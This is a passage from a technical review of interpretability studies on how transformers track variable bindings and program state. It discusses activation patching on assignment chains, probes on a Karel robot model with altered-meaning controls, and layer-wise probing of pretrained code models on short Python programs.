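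In the first layer, the model can't have followed the chain yet, so it can't determine whether line 1 holds the answer and the shortcut will work. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism overrides the shortcut when necessary. The simplest way to do this would be to copy the first constant to the colon in every program and replace it only if another value arrives along the chain. Their patches can't confirm that this copying happens in every program, because both runs have the same constant on line 1 whenever the answer is on another line.

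Testing the model on new programs of the usual length would not reveal any of this, because the shortcut gives the right answer whenever the model uses it. Anyone who saw only the 99.9 per cent accuracy would reasonably assume that the model follows every chain.

### Chains of four hops and more

Patching gives a fairly complete route for chains of two and three hops, but not for chains of four. In four-hop programs, Wu and colleagues can follow the number from the constant to the right-hand side of the second assignment, after which they lose the signal entirely. In their analysis of training, they describe the effects at the third and fourth assignments as late and weak. Yet the model answers four-hop programs as accurately as the others, so the value must reach the colon somehow.

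The value might travel by several routes at once, so that changing one of them isn't enough to change the answer. Or the model might shorten the chain from the other end. In a program that continues with `w = z` and asks for `w`, the model could determine at the later positions that `w` depends on `q` while the 8 is still being copied to `q = b`. It could then copy the 8 from that line to the query, skipping the lines in between. Patching would miss the step that links `w` to `q`, because the variable names are the same in both programs. The published experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

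The model probably doesn't always move values one line at a time. It remained highly accurate on chains of up to 13 hops, over three times the longest in training, as long as the answer wasn't at the top of the program. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a systematic method. But a value that moves one line per layer needs n + 1 moves for n hops: n − 1 from line to line, one to the query variable and one to the colon. Four hops take five moves, which fit between layers 6 and 11, whereas 13 hops take 14 moves and the model has only 12 layers.

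Pointer doubling could resolve a 13-hop chain in four rounds, but the model could also simply pick the constant at the start of the longest chain. The cubic weights prevent this shortcut from working in the training programs. At 13 hops, however, it would always work if the test programs had the usual 16 assignments, because only three lines would be outside the chain and the model would have at most four constants to choose from. Hop-by-hop movement therefore describes well what the patches show for two or three hops, but the method for longer chains is unknown.

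### Whether the model keeps a running state

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model keeps the complete program state. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on the line break after each assignment. The probe had to predict the value of each of the 26 letters at that point in the program, either one of the ten digits or "unassigned".

The probes performed poorly at every layer. The best probe, at layer 6, got 30.87 per cent of the assigned variables right and 8.90 per cent of the complete states. At layer 1, the figures were 21.28 and 7.71 per cent.

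Even these numbers probably overstate what the vectors contain. Under the sampling rule, an average program has about 5.5 constants, of which four or five are different digits. A guess among the digits that have occurred so far would be right more than a fifth of the time by the end of a program, and more often near the start, when fewer digits have occurred. The complete state is easiest to get right after line 1, when only one variable has a value. If the score covers all 16 line breaks equally, getting only that state right would give 6.25 per cent.

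So the probes find no sign of a running state at the line breaks, though this alone can't rule one out. Patching gives further evidence against it. For one program, the researchers patched each token at each layer, and the answer changed only when they patched the right-hand sides of the queried chain or tokens in the query. If the model kept a running state, patching the lines of other chains in between should also have changed the answer.

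For chains of two and three hops that start below the top of the program, patching the `b` in `q = b` changes the answer. This position therefore holds the 8 itself or something computed from it, not just the name, so lookup at the query doesn't explain how the model resolves these chains either.

The evidence best fits a per-line record, although this is an inference from the patching results and the order of the tokens. Because the query comes last, the model can't tell the queried chain from the distractors when it reads an assignment. If it resolves the lines of the queried chain as it reads them, it must also resolve similar lines in the distractors.

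This conflicts with part of the researchers' interpretation. They suggest that the model "tracks only the relevant variable bindings", which is more efficient than representing the entire state. The model does select one value and ignore the rest at the end of the program, but until then it may well keep all the values, spread over the lines that set the variables. If so, a probe at a single line break would miss most of them.

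A direct test would probe each right-hand side for the value of the variable on its left, including on distractor lines. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier at these tokens, but to predict the constant on the line rather than the value that `q` gets from `b` in a line such as `q = b`. The test would also show whether the model resolves lines in chains that start on line 1, where the shortcut makes this unnecessary.

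### Variables that never change

The programs probably never assign the same variable twice, although reassignment is an essential feature of real code. The researchers don't say whether it occurs, and their grammar allows it. But each variable in their examples has only one assignment, and 26 letters are enough to give every line a new variable, even in the 25-line tests. They also treat a program as a graph with one node per variable, which would be ambiguous if a variable had two values at different times. If some programs do reassign variables, the researchers report no separate results for them.

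Without reassignment, line order matters much less, since the model can find the value of `b` by looking for the one earlier line that sets `b`. The experiment therefore shows how a transformer can learn to follow references, but not whether it can track variables whose values change.

Variables in these programs never change value, so maintaining a running state of all of them would help the model little. This makes the evidence against a running state less informative. Training on programs with frequent reassignment might produce a different mechanism.

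### Similar circuits in other small models

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues had already tested transformers on assignment chains with the LEGO task, which they introduced in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (2023). According to Wu and colleagues, this work showed that transformers can develop attention heads that match identical tokens and others that carry out local operations. A model needs to match identical tokens to get from the `b` in `q = b` to the line that sets `b`. Earlier work of this kind focused on longer inputs and on finding paths through graphs, whereas Wu and colleagues studied how the mechanism develops during training.

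Their model was trained only on artificial programs, but some evidence from OpenAI suggests that training on ordinary code leads to something similar. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each component therefore had few connections, which made it easier to see what it did. For a given task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still perform it when the rest was fixed at its average activation.

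In one task, a variable called `current` starts as either an empty set, `current = set()`, or an empty string, `current = ""`. Later, the model has to predict whether `.add` or `+=` follows the name. Gao and colleagues believe the model uses two attention heads to do this. The first, in layer 4, copies the name `current` to the token `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, the second head, in layer 6, uses it to find that token and copies the type to the position of the repeated name.

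The first step puts a variable's name next to its value, and the second uses the name to find the value. This matches what Wu and colleagues found at the right-hand sides, and here it arose from ordinary next-token prediction on code. The task is much easier, however, because it takes a single hop and has two possible answers. The variable also has the same name in every example, so the circuit may not be able to keep several variables apart. The researchers describe the circuit as only partially interpretable and base their account mainly on inspecting the connections. They have some evidence that ordinary dense models work like their sparse ones on other tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, but they did not test this for the variable task.

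A third model calculates with the values instead of only copying them. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the input is a list of equations such as x₇ + x₄₂ → x₂₃, and the model has to find the value of every variable, with all arithmetic modulo 23. The transformer has only two layers but applies them repeatedly. The number of passes grows with the length of the longest chain of dependent equations, so the model doesn't run out of layers when chains are long.

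Each pass performs the same steps at the position of the variable to the right of the arrow. Heads in the first layer copy the names of the variables in the equation to this position. Heads in the second layer use these names to find the variables in earlier equations and copy their values. The feed-forward block then adds the values using waves of the form cos(2πa(x + y + z)/23), which repeat every 23 steps, so the sum is automatically taken modulo 23.

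The first layer here copies the names of the variables to look up. The model doesn't need to copy the name of the variable it is setting, because the equations put that variable on the right and the result goes to that variable's token. In Python, the name is on the left and the value is on the right, so a model has to bring them together first.

The result stored at each equation is a per-line record, but Altabaa and colleagues built much of this into the model. During training, they penalised the model after each pass for any wrong value among the variables that could be computed by then. They also converted each vector into discrete symbols, including one for the value, and back after every pass, which kept small errors from building up. After training on problems with up to 32 variables, the most complete version, which also learned to correct deliberately inserted errors, solved nearly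 all problems with 128. Transformers trained to write out each step could handle only about 40 variables. The experiment shows that per-line records can support long calculations, but not that a model would learn to use them if it had to give only one final answer, as in Wu and colleagues' task.

Each variable in these problems also has just one equation. The second-layer heads retrieve a value from the variable's first occurrence, which is always the right place in this task. If a later equation gave the variable a new value, the heads would still retrieve the old one.

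## Probes on a model trained to write grid-world programs

Wu and colleagues' transformer reads finished programs, but Jin and Rinard trained one to write short programs that steer a robot. They probed the model for the robot's state as it wrote. The robot's position and direction change repeatedly during a program, whereas the variables in the assignment chains probably never did. The probes recovered much of the state, but it took considerably more work to determine whether the model or the probes had computed it.

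### The robot and its programs

The programs are in Karel, a teaching language that dates from the 1970s at Stanford. The robot stands on a grid of 8 by 8 squares, some of which contain obstacles or markers. There are five operations:

- `move` takes the robot one square forward, unless an obstacle is in the way.
- `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn it by 90 degrees.
- `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove one marker on the robot's square. They have no effect if the square already has ten markers or has none left.

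Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 programs, each a random string of 6 to 10 operations. They left out Karel's loops and conditionals, so every operation runs exactly once and produces one new state. They ran each program on five random grids and wrote out the grids as they were before and after the run, followed by the program. Every square is one token, so 640 tokens of grids precede the first operation.

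The training text never shows a grid from the middle of a run. Every training program has at least six operations, so the text also never shows what a shorter program would produce.

The researchers trained a 350-million-parameter model from random weights on these programs alone, using CodeGen, an existing architecture for code models. Training covered 2.5 billion tokens, or about six passes over the data. To test the model, they gave it 10,000 new sets of grids, made with programs of 1 to 10 operations, and had it write a program for each set by choosing the most probable operation at each step. A program counts as correct if it turns all five starting grids into the right results, even if it differs from the generator's program.

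For the first half of training, the model wrote highly repetitive programs, and about 10 per cent were correct. Its programs became much more varied in the third quarter, but only 25 per cent were correct by the end of it. In the last quarter, the figure rose to 92.4 per cent. The model's programs were also shorter on average than the random ones it had learned from. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that this is partly because the model always chose the most probable operation, but a model that merely imitated its training programs would not get more programs right as it moved away from their typical length.

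### What a probe has to recover

Here is part of a grid. The robot (`^`) faces north, and there is an obstacle (`#`) two squares to its east.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  ^  .  #
```

Suppose the model writes the program `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft`. The probe has to recover the following:

| After the operation | Direction | Position relative to the start | Obstacle directly ahead? |
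|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | east | same square | no |
| `move` | east | one square east | yes |
| `turnLeft` | north | one square east | no |

If the obstacle were one square closer, `move` would do nothing and the robot would end where it began. The same program can therefore lead to different states on different grids, and the researchers traced it on all five.

The probes predicted only these three features, not others such as the number of markers. Jin and Rinard averaged the model's vectors over all layers to get one list of 1,024 numbers per step. They trained three kinds of probe on these lists: a linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, and another with two. Each probe's overall score is the geometric mean of its accuracies on the three features.

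The model chooses each operation from a vector, and the probe must use that vector to find the state *after* the operation. In the example, the first vector comes from a point where the model has read the grids but no part of the program. A successful probe would find from this vector that the robot will face east after the first operation. This is a reasonable test because the vector determines which operation comes next, but it means that the state the researchers call current is one operation ahead of the text the model has read.

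### Accuracy and its relation to correct programs

At the end of training, the linear probe scored 63.2 per cent, the probe with one hidden layer 79.1 per cent, and the one with two hidden layers 82.3 per cent.

Accuracy varied widely between the features in these averages. For the probe with two hidden layers, accuracy on the robot's position fell from 93.3 per cent after one operation to 62.9 per cent after eight. Jin and Rinard take the decline as a sign that the model executes the program and makes errors that accumulate. Accuracy on obstacles stayed close to 80 per cent throughout. The linear probe identified the robot's direction after one operation only 46.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. If the model stores the direction in a simple form, averaging over the layers may have obscured it.

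These figures are hard to judge because the researchers don't report how well a probe would do if it always guessed the most common value of each feature. Only `move` changes the robot's position, so early in a program, guessing that the robot hasn't moved should often be right.

During the second half of training, the probes' scores rose with the share of correct programs. A straight-line fit explains 90 per cent of the variation for the linear probe, and 89 and 82 per cent for the other two. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from about ten snapshots of one training run, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated. In the first half, the scores were erratic and sometimes high for a trivial reason. At one point the model answered every set of grids with the same program of nine `pickMarker` operations, and a probe can easily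 learn what that program does.

Jin and Rinard designed the training data to test whether the model was only reproducing memorized states. If it was, the probes should fail for the first five operations, whose results never appeared in training. They succeeded there, and in most cases did better than later in the program. There are also signs that the model uses some memory, since the linear probe's accuracy on direction rises to 59.9 per cent at the sixth operation, the first whose results appeared in training, and then falls again. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model uses both memory and inference.

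### States further ahead

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the state one and two operations ahead. They compared these probes with a baseline that assumes the true current state will stay the same.

| | Current state | One operation later | Two operations later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
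| Baseline | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only one probe beats the baseline, by less than two points, when predicting two operations ahead. But the baseline has an advantage because it starts from the true state, which the probe has to infer from the vectors. If the best probe only recovered the current state and assumed no change, its accuracy one operation later would be roughly 0.823 × 0.839, or 69 per cent, plus a few predictions that were correct by chance. It reached 79.2 per cent. So the vectors probably contain information about what comes next, unless the probe's errors fall mostly on states that are about to change.

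An earlier version of the study, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023), supports this more clearly. It used shorter programs and probed only for the robot's direction. Guessing from the true current direction could be right at most 62.2 per cent of the time for the direction one operation ahead and 40.7 per cent for two. When the linear probe had the current direction right, it predicted these future directions with 68.4 and 61.0 per cent accuracy, though those cases may have been easier.

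The researchers suggest that the model represents what it intends to write. The prompt is a simpler source of the same information, because it contains the finished grids. When a correct program has one or two operations left, the model could copy the future state from the prompt.

### Giving the operations a different meaning

The model's vectors might contain only the starting grids and a list of the operations written so far, and the probe itself might be running the program in all these results. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. The usual control, which trains a probe on random labels, can't test it because random labels don't follow systematically from the operations.

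Their solution was to keep the model, its programs and its saved vectors as they were and change only what the operations mean. In the milder version, which they call *flip*, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` swap meanings. In the stronger one, called *adversarial*, all five operations change:

| Operation | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| `pickMarker` | unchanged | turn right |
| `putMarker` | unchanged | turn left |
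| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | unchanged | turn left |

The researchers then ran every program again from the same starting grids under the new meanings. This is what happens to the example program:

| After the operation | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | facing east, same square | facing west, same square | facing north, one square north |
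| `move` | facing east, one square east | facing west, one square west | facing west, one square north |
| `turnLeft` | facing north, one square east | facing north, one square west | facing north, one square north |

Finally, they trained a new probe to predict the new states from the old vectors and compared its accuracy with the original probe's.

If the vectors contain only the grids and the list of operations, both probes have to learn what five operations mean and apply them in order. Neither set of meanings has an advantage, so the two probes should be about equally accurate. If the vectors contain the robot's actual state, the original probe can read it directly, while the new one has to convert it into something else and should do worse.

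The conversion is easy under the flip meanings because, as long as no obstacle interferes, the robot's path is the mirror image of the original. It can be impossible under the adversarial meanings. For example, `pickMarker` originally does nothing on a square without markers, but its adversarial meaning turns the robot right. A probe given only the original state could not detect whether that turn had happened, because the original state is the same with or without `pickMarker`.

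These are the scores for the current state at the end of training:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original probe was better in every comparison, and the gap was larger for the adversarial meanings, as expected if the vectors contain the robot's state. In the first half of training, the gap between the original and flip probes was close to zero even when the original probe scored well, so those early scores were due to the probe itself. Jin and Rinard conclude that the syntactic record hypothesis is false.

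The experiment rules out only that the vectors contain nothing but a record of the operations. For the state two operations earlier, the probe with two hidden layers reached 85.4 per cent under the original meanings and 83.1 per cent under the adversarial ones. The model had no reason to compute states under meanings that it never encountered. Easy cases will account for part of the 83.1 per cent, but the vectors most likely also contain a record of the operations that a sufficiently powerful probe can use to run the program under either set of meanings. We can't tell from the gap how much of the original probe's accuracy comes from this record and how much from a state that the model computed.

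### Flaws in the control, and a second attempt

Jin and Rinard, who invented this control, also published the most detailed criticism of it. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) identifies two flaws that could produce a gap even if the hypothesis were true.

The adversarial task may simply be harder. In the original language, the two marker operations affect none of the three features, so a probe can ignore them. Under the adversarial meanings, they turn the robot, so the probe has to follow five operations instead of three.

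The other flaw is that the prompt includes the finished grids, which show what the program does under the original meanings. A probe can use a copy of these grids to predict the original states near the end of a program, but the grids are much less help in predicting the adversarial states. The original probe would then have an advantage even if the model had not interpreted the program at all.

In the new experiment, the researchers avoided the first problem by changing the meanings of only `move`, `turnLeft` and `turnRight`, giving each the meaning of another. Random programs contain all three equally often, so the changed language produces the same mixture of paths as the original and is no harder to follow. They avoided the second problem by using random programs instead of the model's own and replacing the finished grids in the prompt with the starting grids.

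They also worked out when a gap counts as evidence. Let acc(A, B) be the accuracy of a probe for states under meaning B, applied to a model that learned from programs with meaning A. If M is the original meaning and M′ the changed one, the contribution of the model's training is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M).

Measuring this would require training a second model on the changed language. The gap that the researchers can measure with a second probe alone is

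acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′).

If acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M), the second gap can't exceed the first, and a positive result shows that the model's training made a difference. When two operations swap meanings, the condition holds exactly, because renaming the operations turns one case into the other. For the three-way exchange, the condition is plausible but less obvious.

The gap was still positive for all three kinds of probe by the end of training, and it was almost unchanged when only `move` and `turnLeft` swapped meanings, the case in which the condition is exact. Raw accuracy was much lower than in the first study. Probes with two hidden layers were about 51 per cent accurate for states after 6 to 10 operations, with a gap of about 15 points. For states after fewer or more operations than in any training program, accuracy was higher, at about 58 per cent, but the gap was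 only about 7 points. Judged by accuracy alone, the model would seem to represent unfamiliar states better than familiar ones.

When `turnLeft` and `turnRight` swapped meanings, the gap was around zero. Jin and Rinard reply that the mirrored states are too similar to the originals for this version to detect anything, and that one positive result from a valid comparison is enough. The second point is logically right, because the syntactic record hypothesis predicts no gap for any fair change of meaning. A single reliable gap therefore refutes it, while a missing gap fits both hypotheses. Their reply also means that little is added by the flip results from the first study, where the gap was small and the prompt included the finished grids.

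This second experiment makes the main claim considerably stronger, but it is not an independent replication, since the same researchers used the same task and architecture, and the model reached the same final accuracy of 92.4 per cent. Jin's doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (2024), combines the two studies and concludes that language models can learn the hidden variables behind their training text. That is a fair description of this model, but it is a large step from a model trained on programs for one robot on a small grid to language models in general.

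### Following someone else's program

Jin and Rinard ran two further tests in which the model's task was closer to reading code than in the main experiment. In one, they made the model follow the generator's random program instead of choosing its own operations. By the end of training, the probes were less accurate on these programs than on the model's own, especially for the current and future states. This is unsurprising, since those states depend on a random operation the model has not yet read.

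In the other test, they also replaced the finished grids with empty ones, so that the model had only the starting grids and the program to go on. Nothing in its training resembled such a prompt. These are the scores for the state after the last operation that the model had read:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60.5 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| One hidden layer | 79.8 | 79.5 | 64.7 |
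| Two hidden layers | 82.5 | 82.4 | 77.7 |

The original scores are only a few points below those for the same state when the model writes its own program. Since no finished grids are available, the model or the probe must have derived the state from the operations. The flip gap has almost disappeared, and the adversarial gap may again reflect the harder task. Together with the second study, which found a gap under fairer conditions with similar prompts, these results suggest that the model tracks the robot to some degree while it reads. It was trained to predict operations from grids and seems to have acquired this ability as a by-product.

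### One robot instead of many variables

The probes can recover the robot's state at every step, but they would do equally well whether the model updated a stored state or worked the state out afresh each time. The model needs to know where the robot is to choose each operation, and it could work this out from the grids and the operations so far. Li and colleagues found transformers that gave the right arrangement after every permutation in a sequence without updating it step by step, and turns and moves could combine in a similar way. Averaging the vectors over the layers removes the information that might have distinguished the two methods.

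It is also hard to rule out a per-line record, which would contain only the values that each operation changes. After `turnLeft`, it would contain the robot's new direction but not its position. The researchers report accuracy for each feature and each number of operations, but not for each type of operation, so it's unclear whether a probe can still read the position after a turn.

Karel also requires almost no binding of values to names. The robot always has one position and one direction, and a model can reserve a fixed part of its vector for each, whereas a Python program can introduce new names at any point. The most similar task in Karel is keeping the five grids apart, but there are always five and they always appear in the same order. The programs also contain no loops or branches, and the only thing resembling a condition is that an obstacle stops a `move`.

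The changed meanings are also limited as evidence because they apply only to the probe's labels, after the model has learned the one set of meanings in its data. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) cites Jin and Rinard's work and proposes a different test, in which the prompt contains formal rules for the language and the researchers change these rules but not the programs. This tests whether a model applies the meanings it is given, which it can fail to do even if it represents the usual ones well.

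### Whether the model uses the state

The control that Jin and Rinard call an intervention changes the meaning of the operations but never the model's activations, so their evidence that the state matters to the model's choices is correlational. Rinard said in MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* that the results are consistent with the model using the states to solve the task, but "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question."

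A direct test would alter the vector to encode a robot facing north instead of east, and check whether the model then writes the operation that suits the new heading. Jin and Rinard cite such an experiment on the board game Othello, in which a model's later moves were consistent with the altered board. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar test on a model that directs a taxi through a street network. At one layer, the researchers subtracted the direction in the vector representing the taxi's actual intersection and added the one for another intersection. The model then chose the move that leads from the new intersection to the destination in 93.0 per cent of 200 cases. It never did so without the change, and did so in 8.0 per cent of cases when the researchers used the directions of random intersections.

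How strongly a model depends on such a state may also vary with its training. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) compares models that solve Rubik's cubes, some of them explicitly trained to predict the cube's state. Probes recovered the state more accurately from the models with this training, and editing their internal representation of it was more likely to change their next move to one that suited the edited cube. Jin and Rinard's model was trained only to predict the next token.

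## Probes and interventions on pretrained models reading short Python programs

*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines how sixteen models pretrained on large collections of text and code process short Python programs without further training. Wu and colleagues and Jin and Rinard, by contrast, each trained a model on a single kind of artificial program. Chen, Guo and colleagues looked for the layer at which the answer appears in a model's activations and the layer from which the model can use it, and found that the two are often far apart. They first published the study in June 2026 and have since revised and retitled it, changing some of their conclusions about loops and about why models fail.

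### The programs and the models

The 24,300 programs fall into six families of 4,050 each. Every answer is a single digit, so all programs have the same possible answers and the model needs only one token to answer.

| Family | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Value tracking | Follow a digit that the program passes on unchanged |
| Computing | Carry out two to four steps of arithmetic |
| Conditional | Work out which branches run |
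| Function call | Follow a value through one to three nested functions that each compute something |
| Loop | Find the result of two to four iterations |
| Loop unrolled | Do the same when the iterations are separate lines |

Here is a value-tracking program in their style:

```
def handle(x, mode):
    return x

def process(y, debug):
    return handle(y, 4)

total = process(7, 2)
# The value of total is "
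```

The answer is 7. The last line of code passes 7 to `y`, `process` passes it to `x`, and it is returned unchanged as `total`, so this is an assignment chain written with functions. The program's depth is the number of nested functions, here two. The digits 4 and 2 are distractors passed to unused parameters.

Value-tracking programs vary in depth (one to three), in the number of distractors per function (none to two) and in whether the digit passes through functions, through lists and dictionaries, or through an object's methods. The other families also have three settings with three levels each, so every family has 27 combinations, with 150 programs per combination. The researchers chose names at random from lists of common ones and ran every program to check its answer.

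Thirteen of the models belong to the Qwen series, and the others are Llama-2-7B, CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The 16 models have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers.

### Two ways to read out the answer

Both of the study's measures use the vector at the last token of the prompt, the opening quotation mark after "is". Let h be this vector after layer ℓ. For the first measure, the researchers fit a separate linear probe at each layer:

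p_probe = softmax(W h + b)

Softmax converts the eleven scores, one for each digit and one for "anything else", into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers trained the eleventh class on similar programs whose answers have more than one digit. Without this class, the probe would always predict a digit, even at layers where the vector contains no information about the answer. The researchers call the answer *available* at a layer if the correct digit gets the highest probability there.

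The second measure, *context-stripped decoding*, uses the model's own later layers instead of a probe. The researchers run the model on a prompt that contains only the final comment, without the program. At layer ℓ they replace the vector at the last token with h from the full run, and the remaining layers continue from there. Those layers can't consult the program, so any information about it has to come from h. The bare comment makes some digits likelier than others even without a patch, and the researchers subtract this preference:

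p_model = softmax(z_patched − z_bare)

Here z_patched are the scores from the run with the replaced vector, and z_bare are the scores from the same short prompt without the replacement. Both cover the same eleven classes. The answer is *ready* at the first layer where this measure and the probe both give the correct digit.

### One program, layer by layer

The averages for value tracking in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B suggest roughly what happens to a program like the one above, with layers numbered from 0 to 27:

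| Layer | Probe | Later layers without the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Another digit, or "anything else" | Another digit |
| 2 | 7 | Another digit |
| 3 to 15 | Usually 7 | Usually another digit |
| About 16 | 7 | 7 |
| 27 | 7 | 7, which is also the model's answer |

Chen and colleagues call the interval between availability and readiness *brewing*. It spans an average of 13.7 layers for value tracking and 10.7 layers over all six families, about 38 per cent of the model's depth. The averages for the sixteen models range from 24 to 42 per cent. These averages include only programs that reach both points, so they leave out many of the hard ones.

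The researchers think the vector contains the answer at an early layer, and the following layers convert it into a form the model can use. The measures don't rule out other explanations.

Readiness can't come before availability, because its definition requires the probe to be right too. The probe was right no later than the patched run in 74.2 per cent of programs. In the rest, the definition can hide that the patched run was right first. Availability requires only one success among 28 probes, so a lucky guess counts. Chen and colleagues tested for luck by requiring the probe to be right at two or three layers in a row, and the average gap stayed at around ten layers. They also found that the probe's confidence in the correct digit was clearly above chance at the layer where it typically first succeeds.

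What the early probes find may not be a value that the model has tracked. If a function chain has no distractors, the answer is the only digit in the program, so any attention head that copies digits to the last token would make it available without following the functions. In the computing family, the first correct layer hardly changes when a program has four arithmetic steps instead of two, although a longer calculation should finish later. A probe could be guessing from cues there. In the loop programs, for example, answers cluster between 3 and 6, and more iterations tend to produce larger ones. Comparison with a good baseline would show how much of the probes' accuracy such guesses could explain.

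Removing the program also prevents attention heads in the middle layers from fetching values from its lines, as they can in a normal run. If a model normally retrieves the 7 at layer 15, context-stripped decoding from earlier layers has to fail, because the patched run has no line to retrieve it from. A long gap may therefore mean the model looks the value up late, rather than slowly converting an answer it already has.

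### Four outcomes

Chen and colleagues sort the programs into four groups. If the answer becomes ready, the program is *resolved* when the model outputs it and *overprocessed* when the model outputs something else. If the answer never becomes ready, the program is *misresolved* when the patched runs settle on a wrong answer in the last quarter of the layers, and *unresolved* when they don't settle.

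These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from an earlier version of the study, and the counts in the latest version agree with them:

| Family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value tracking | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Conditional | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Loop unrolled | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |
| Function call | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
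| Computing | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |

The analysis excludes programs for which the probe is wrong at every layer. These make up less than 2 per cent of the value tracking programs, 4.3 per cent of the computing programs and 5.9 per cent of the function call programs.

Larger models resolve more programs. In the Qwen2.5-Coder series, the share rises from 18 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters to 50.3 per cent at 14 billion. The relative length of brewing changes much less, so it is a poor indicator of how well a model does.

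The resolved share is also lower than the model's accuracy, because the model sometimes answers correctly on programs that never became ready by this definition. Chen and colleagues found that context-stripped decoding gives the correct digit at the last layer in only 28.4 per cent of these cases. They conclude that the model partly depends on the original program, or on a route that the shortened run doesn't reproduce. But no computation remains after the last layer, so by the formula the patched scores there equal the scores from the full run, and missing context can't explain the difference. It must come from how the measure scores the digits, most likely from the subtraction of z_bare, so some programs count as "not ready" only because of the measure.

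### Following an unchanged value

Value tracking comes closest to the assignment chains of the earlier sections, and it is the family that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B handles best. The best probe, at layer 24, finds the answer in 95.7 per cent of programs. Longer chains lower the model's success:

| Depth | Resolved | Unresolved | Correct answers among programs that never become ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5 | 5.6 | 63.3 |
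| 3 | 63.4 | 14.7 | 27.3 |

The latest version of the study calls the effect of depth on the outcomes moderate but gives no figures for it. The figures for resolved and unresolved programs come from an earlier version. Together with the last column, they imply that the model answers at least about 81 per cent of the programs correctly at depth one and at least about 67 per cent at depth three.

Distractors reduce the share of programs that resolve more than depth does. The share falls from 86.6 per cent with no distractors to 61.8 per cent with two per function, a drop of almost 25 percentage points, compared with 14 for two extra levels of nesting. The model seems to have more trouble picking the right digit out of several than carrying it through another function. The two effects aren't entirely separate, since a deeper program has more functions and so more distractors in total.

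The small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained made almost no errors on its chains, but it was trained on exactly that format, whereas the question format was unfamiliar to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Some of the larger model's errors probably come more from the format than from the program. In a sample of 112 overprocessed programs, 28 ended with an output that wasn't a digit. Extra training on code doesn't help either, since Qwen2.5-7B, the general model with the same architecture, resolves 80.6 per cent of value-tracking programs, ten percentage points more than the version specialised for code.

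A shortcut could account for part of the success. Chen and colleagues printed two value-tracking examples, the simplest and the most complex, and in both the answer is the first digit on the last line of code. If that holds throughout the family, a model could copy this digit without looking at the functions. The effect of depth is evidence against models relying only on this shortcut, since the rule would work just as well for three functions as for one. But models might also copy less reliably as the program gets longer and contains more digits.

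The researchers report that, among programs that never became ready, the answer digit appears in the text more often in those the model got right, by 27.3 percentage points for value tracking. This is strange because no line in a value-tracking program changes the digit, so it should appear somewhere in every one.

None of these programs reassigns a variable, so, like the chains of Wu and colleagues, they don't test whether a model can track changes in a variable's value.

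### Changing the activations

Chen and colleagues used interventions to test whether the layer at which an answer becomes ready affects the model. In one experiment, they moved the vector at the last token into a neutral prompt for the value of `x`. This time the model could output any token in its vocabulary, and they subtracted nothing from its scores. The table shows how often it produced the correct digit.

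| Family | 2 to 8 layers before readiness | At readiness | 2 to 4 layers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value tracking | 5.1 | 31.5 | 50.9 |
| Conditional | 17.2 | 43.9 | 50.5 |
| Computing | 5.6 | 27.8 | 29.6 |
| Function call | 4.9 | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| Loop | 9.9 | 19.8 | 26.6 |
| Loop unrolled | 13.3 | 31.7 | 32.2 |

The average rise at readiness is 21.2 points. The definition of readiness doesn't guarantee this rise, because the researchers measured it with a different prompt and without restricting the choice to digits, so it shows that something changes around that layer. But in every family, the transfer fails more often than it works, even at the layer where the answer is supposedly ready. "Ready" therefore means that the correct digit has the highest corrected score when the choice is limited to digits, which is much weaker than the model having a value it can use anywhere.

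A second experiment dealt with overprocessed programs. The researchers took the vector from the layer where the answer became ready and mixed it into a later layer of the same run, using 30 per cent of the old vector and 70 per cent of the current one. Mixing it in two layers after its source corrected 67.3 per cent of the wrong answers in value tracking and between 36.7 and 52.2 per cent in the other families. The effect weakened with distance, falling to 35.1 per cent for value tracking at six layers. Replacing the later vector entirely corrected only 10.4 per cent on average.

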